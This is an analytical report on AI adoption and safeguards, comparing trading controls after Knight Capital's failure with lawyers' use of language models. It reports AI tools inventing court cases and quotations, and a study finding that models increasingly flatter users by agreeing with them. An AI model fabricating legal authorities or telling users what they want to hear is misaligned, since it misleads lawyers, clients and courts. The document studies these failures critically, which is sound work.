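The EU regulation exempts an algorithm from its testing requirements if it only proposes trades and a person executes them. Like the FDA's exemption for decision-support software, this treats a human decision as a substitute for testing. The experiments on automation bias give reasons to doubt that a human decision can replace testing.

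Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). That is less than 3% of what the firm lost on the trades, so the loss was a far stronger deterrent than the penalty. Knight had already merged with another trading company, Getco, in July 2013.

The failure badly damaged Knight, but regulators didn't make people approve each order again. Four years later, the EU wrote its standards for firms whose systems trade by themselves. This supports the idea that limits, monitoring and testing can make autonomy acceptable to a regulator. It doesn't show that adoption depends on them, since automated trading came before the detailed safeguards and was already widespread when the SEC adopted its rule in 2010.

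### How far trading resembles the work of AI agents

A stock order is mostly just a share, a price and a quantity, so software can check every order against a limit. A payment is nearly as simple. If a bank restricts an agent to 100 payments a day of at most $1,000 each, the agent can't pay out more than $100,000 in a day, even if it misreads invoices or a fraudster tricks it. The bank can rely on that figure without knowing the agent's error rate, which is useful when the main worry is an unusually bad outcome.

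The payment limit does not stop the same agent from emailing customers' records to a stranger or promising a supplier better terms. Those actions need separate restrictions, and many actions, such as giving legal advice, cannot be controlled with a numerical limit. The precedent therefore works well for agents with a few standard actions, but much less well for an agent that can use email, a web browser and a company's files.

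Stopping an agent can also cause harm. Cancelling a stock order usually has no lasting effect, but if someone halts an agent while it is moving a customer's insurance, it may have ended the old policy without starting the new one. The EU regulation addresses a similar problem in trading by requiring that firms be able to shut down a system without creating disorderly markets. A bank would have to work out how to stop an agent safely for each task.

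Language-model agents are also harder to test than Power Peg, which would presumably have failed the same test every time. An agent can pass a test in one run and fail it in the next, as happened in Sarkar's small trial.

Knight had checks in its customer interface and its order management system, but the fault arose later, in the router. A check can only catch errors that arise before it, and this lesson applies directly to AI agents. A bank should therefore put its payment limit in the system that releases the money, where the agent can't change it, rather than in the agent's instructions.

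### How invented citations reach a court

Lawyers took up language models without anything like these controls. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline over an injury used ChatGPT to find precedents. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such decisions, records that their filing cited at least six cases that didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these cases, the passenger's lawyers supplied copies of the judgments, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the cases after being questioned.

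Fabricated citations usually reach a court when a lawyer asks a model for cases that support an argument and pastes its answer into a filing without looking up the cases. The other side then searches for the cases and can't find them. The lawyer could have checked whether each case existed in a minute or two.

In *Ayinde v. Haringey*, decided in June 2025, the English High Court dealt with two such filings together. A barrister in a housing case had cited five cases that didn't exist. In the other, an £89 million claim, 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's legal research. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also held that guidance alone was not enough, and that heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical steps to ensure lawyers followed it.

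More cases have followed. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a $21 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented. In another, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep.

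A senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, and two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the Guardian report quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may never have decided to use AI for legal research, and lawyers could easily breach a firm's policy on approved tools by accident.

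### What the counts can and can't show

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, had identified 2,334 such cases by late November 2026. The quarterly total fell from 462 to 435 and then 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. He has built a tool that detects false citations, so he has no obvious reason to play the problem down.

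The decline may be smaller than it looks. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May and grew by 879 over about the next six months. If decisions came at an even pace, only about 700 of those date from after 17 May. The rest, roughly a fifth, would be older decisions that Charlotin found late. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise in the same way.

The database is also limited by design to decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few where AI use remained unconfirmed. It therefore misses false citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before the court mentioned them. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get.

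Attribution is often uncertain as well. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write that section, and the court didn't determine where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a different tracker still listed the case as an AI incident. The barrister in *Ayinde* also denied using AI, but the judges didn't accept the explanation. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed such material were most often using chatbots. But Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which reviewed incidents up to December 2025, found that most records didn't identify a particular model, so it's unclear which tools cause most of the errors.

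The biggest limitation of these records is that nobody knows how many filings involve AI. The database therefore can't show whether AI-assisted filings are getting more or less reliable, or whether they contain more errors than other filings. For example, if courts recorded 500 false citations in a year when lawyers filed 1 million documents with AI's help, and 1,000 in a year when they filed 4 million, the count would have doubled while the error rate halved.

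Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64% of 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed British incidents to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. These figures don't show that lawyers check their work more carefully, because lawyers may use AI less often or correct more errors before filing.

Knight's case is an extreme example of this problem. Its unused code sat on live servers for nine years without causing a disaster, and other brokers may have had similar gaps and better luck. A record of failures can help explain how a missing control leads to a loss, but deployers can't use it to estimate how likely that loss is, which they need to know to decide how much the control is worth.

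### Errors in legal research tools

Legal publishers sell tools that search a database of real cases before they answer, which should prevent most invented cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it, so most of these errors weren't invented cases. Some of the test questions contained false premises, which probably made them harder than ordinary research questions.

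A lawyer who asked ten separate questions, each with a 17% chance of error, would have an 84% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. At an error rate of 1%, the chance would still be about 10%. But the researchers tested the tools in 2024, and models have improved greatly since, so 17% to 33% is a poor estimate of current error rates. The 2025 article is now mainly useful as evidence of what lawyers were buying at the time.

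Invented references seem to be disappearing from AI output. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian report by Губайловский, describes a Stanford study which found that the newest models almost never make up references, but that models have become more inclined to agree with their users. The study wasn't about legal tools, but if they behave the same way, a lawyer with a weak argument might get real cases with an overly favorable account of what they decided.

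Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose filing cited real cases but quoted passages that weren't in them. This kind of error takes much longer to check than an invented case, because someone has to read the judgment. After learning that the quotations didn't exist, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate description in place. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had written rules on using AI and had trained over 200 staff. The court fined the lawyer $2,500 but did not fine the firm.

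### What a lawyer must do

The American Bar Association set out lawyers' duties when using AI in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion interprets the association's model rules and isn't binding by itself, since each state sets its own rules. Lawyers should understand the abilities and limits of each tool they use. They need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the contract isn't enough. They must tell the client about AI use if the client asks, or if the output will influence a significant decision in the case. They must check what they file and correct any false statement to the court. Managers must set clear policies and make sure staff are trained. Lawyers who bill by the hour can charge only for the time the work took.

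The opinion allows the amount of checking to vary. A lawyer who has compared a tool's summaries with a sample of the contracts and found them accurate may not need to read all the rest. This is a modest form of staged autonomy, because a test result justifies less review. The opinion doesn't specify a sample size or when to repeat the test, so a lawyer could check ten contracts once and rely on the result long after the provider has changed the model.

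Courts have focused on filings. UNC Law Library cites a state court rule that requires verification in filings that the legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The accuracy requirement matters more as false descriptions of real cases replace imaginary cases.

### Lawyers who didn't wait for safeguards

These failures haven't stopped lawyers from using AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working temporarily at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Individual lawyers may well have become more careful after reading about sanctions, but any such caution hasn't noticeably reduced overall use.

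Many lawyers adopted general chatbots when the tools regularly invented cases, most firms had no way to measure errors, and the only safeguard was a professional who might not check the output. These lawyers adopted the tools because of misplaced trust, which is a serious problem for the claim that people adopt AI once transparency, oversight and evaluation have earned their trust.

A defender of the adoption claim can reply that these cases involved individuals using AI, while the claim concerns organisations that let a system act alone, which few law firms have done. A lawyer can ask a chatbot for precedents even if the firm doesn't let software file documents by itself. In the recorded cases, a person generally decided what to file, and many of those people weren't lawyers.

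The reply is right about autonomy, but it means accepting that safeguards don't govern ordinary use of AI, which is most use. Individuals and institutions are also harder to separate than it implies. The court in *Mata* fined the firm along with its lawyers, the crown prosecutor was acting for a public authority, and Brinsa's example involved a firm that had done most of what a governance consultant would recommend. The errors in the lawyers' filings got through even though a person with a licence at stake had approved the filings. That should worry any institution that plans to rely on a professional's signature when it delegates more to AI.

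### A law firm that delivers its services through AI

Garfield.Law, by contrast, went to its regulator first. The company helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. In spring 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised it as the first purely AI-based law firm in England and Wales. Approval took eight months, according to the Law Gazette.

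The SRA wanted assurance that Garfield could check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system can't propose case law, and it takes each step only with the client's approval. The firm agreed to closer oversight of claims in the launch phase. Named solicitors are accountable for all the system's outputs, and the firm must carry insurance. The UK government's *Illustrative use cases for the Legal Services AI Growth Lab* adds that the regulator agreed arrangements for monitoring the service, and that users receive clear information about its limitations.

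The ban on case law is probably the most effective of these conditions. The regulator removed the task that produces invented precedents instead of relying on a solicitor to catch them, much as a trading limit blocks an order even if nobody notices it. The £10,000 ceiling restricts how much a client can lose on a claim. Client approval is a weaker safeguard, because a small business owner knows whether a customer has paid an invoice but may not spot a procedural mistake.

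Garfield is therefore not an autonomous system, and the SRA said so plainly in its announcement. It is unclear how much a lawyer still does. At launch the founder, Philip Young, told the Law Gazette that he was checking every output himself, which would not be possible if the service grew. After Garfield won a trial in June 2026, Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, reported that no lawyer had overseen the pre-trial work. The UK government says that a regulated solicitor supervises the service. Both could be true if Young now supervises the system as a whole and no longer reads each document, but neither account makes this clear.

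The trial concerned £7,000 in fees owed to a freelance human resources consultant. The Pioneer's *AI-Powered law firm wins court case against human lawyers in UK first* (2026) reports that Garfield prepared the legal documents, witness statements and case bundles for about £400, then instructed a human barrister for the three-hour hearing at Wandsworth County Court. The judge found for the consultant and dismissed a counterclaim. The win shows that the documents were good enough for a contested trial, but the consultant may simply have had the better case, and the barrister deserves some of the credit.

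*Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the SRA went on to authorise LawFairy, which delivers immigration services entirely through AI. A mistake about someone's right to a visa could do far more harm than the loss of a £10,000 debt claim, and an appeal may take months. To judge whether this model works, an outsider would need to know how many claims Garfield has handled, how often a solicitor had to correct its documents and how many clients lost money through its errors. Neither Garfield nor the SRA appears to have published those figures.
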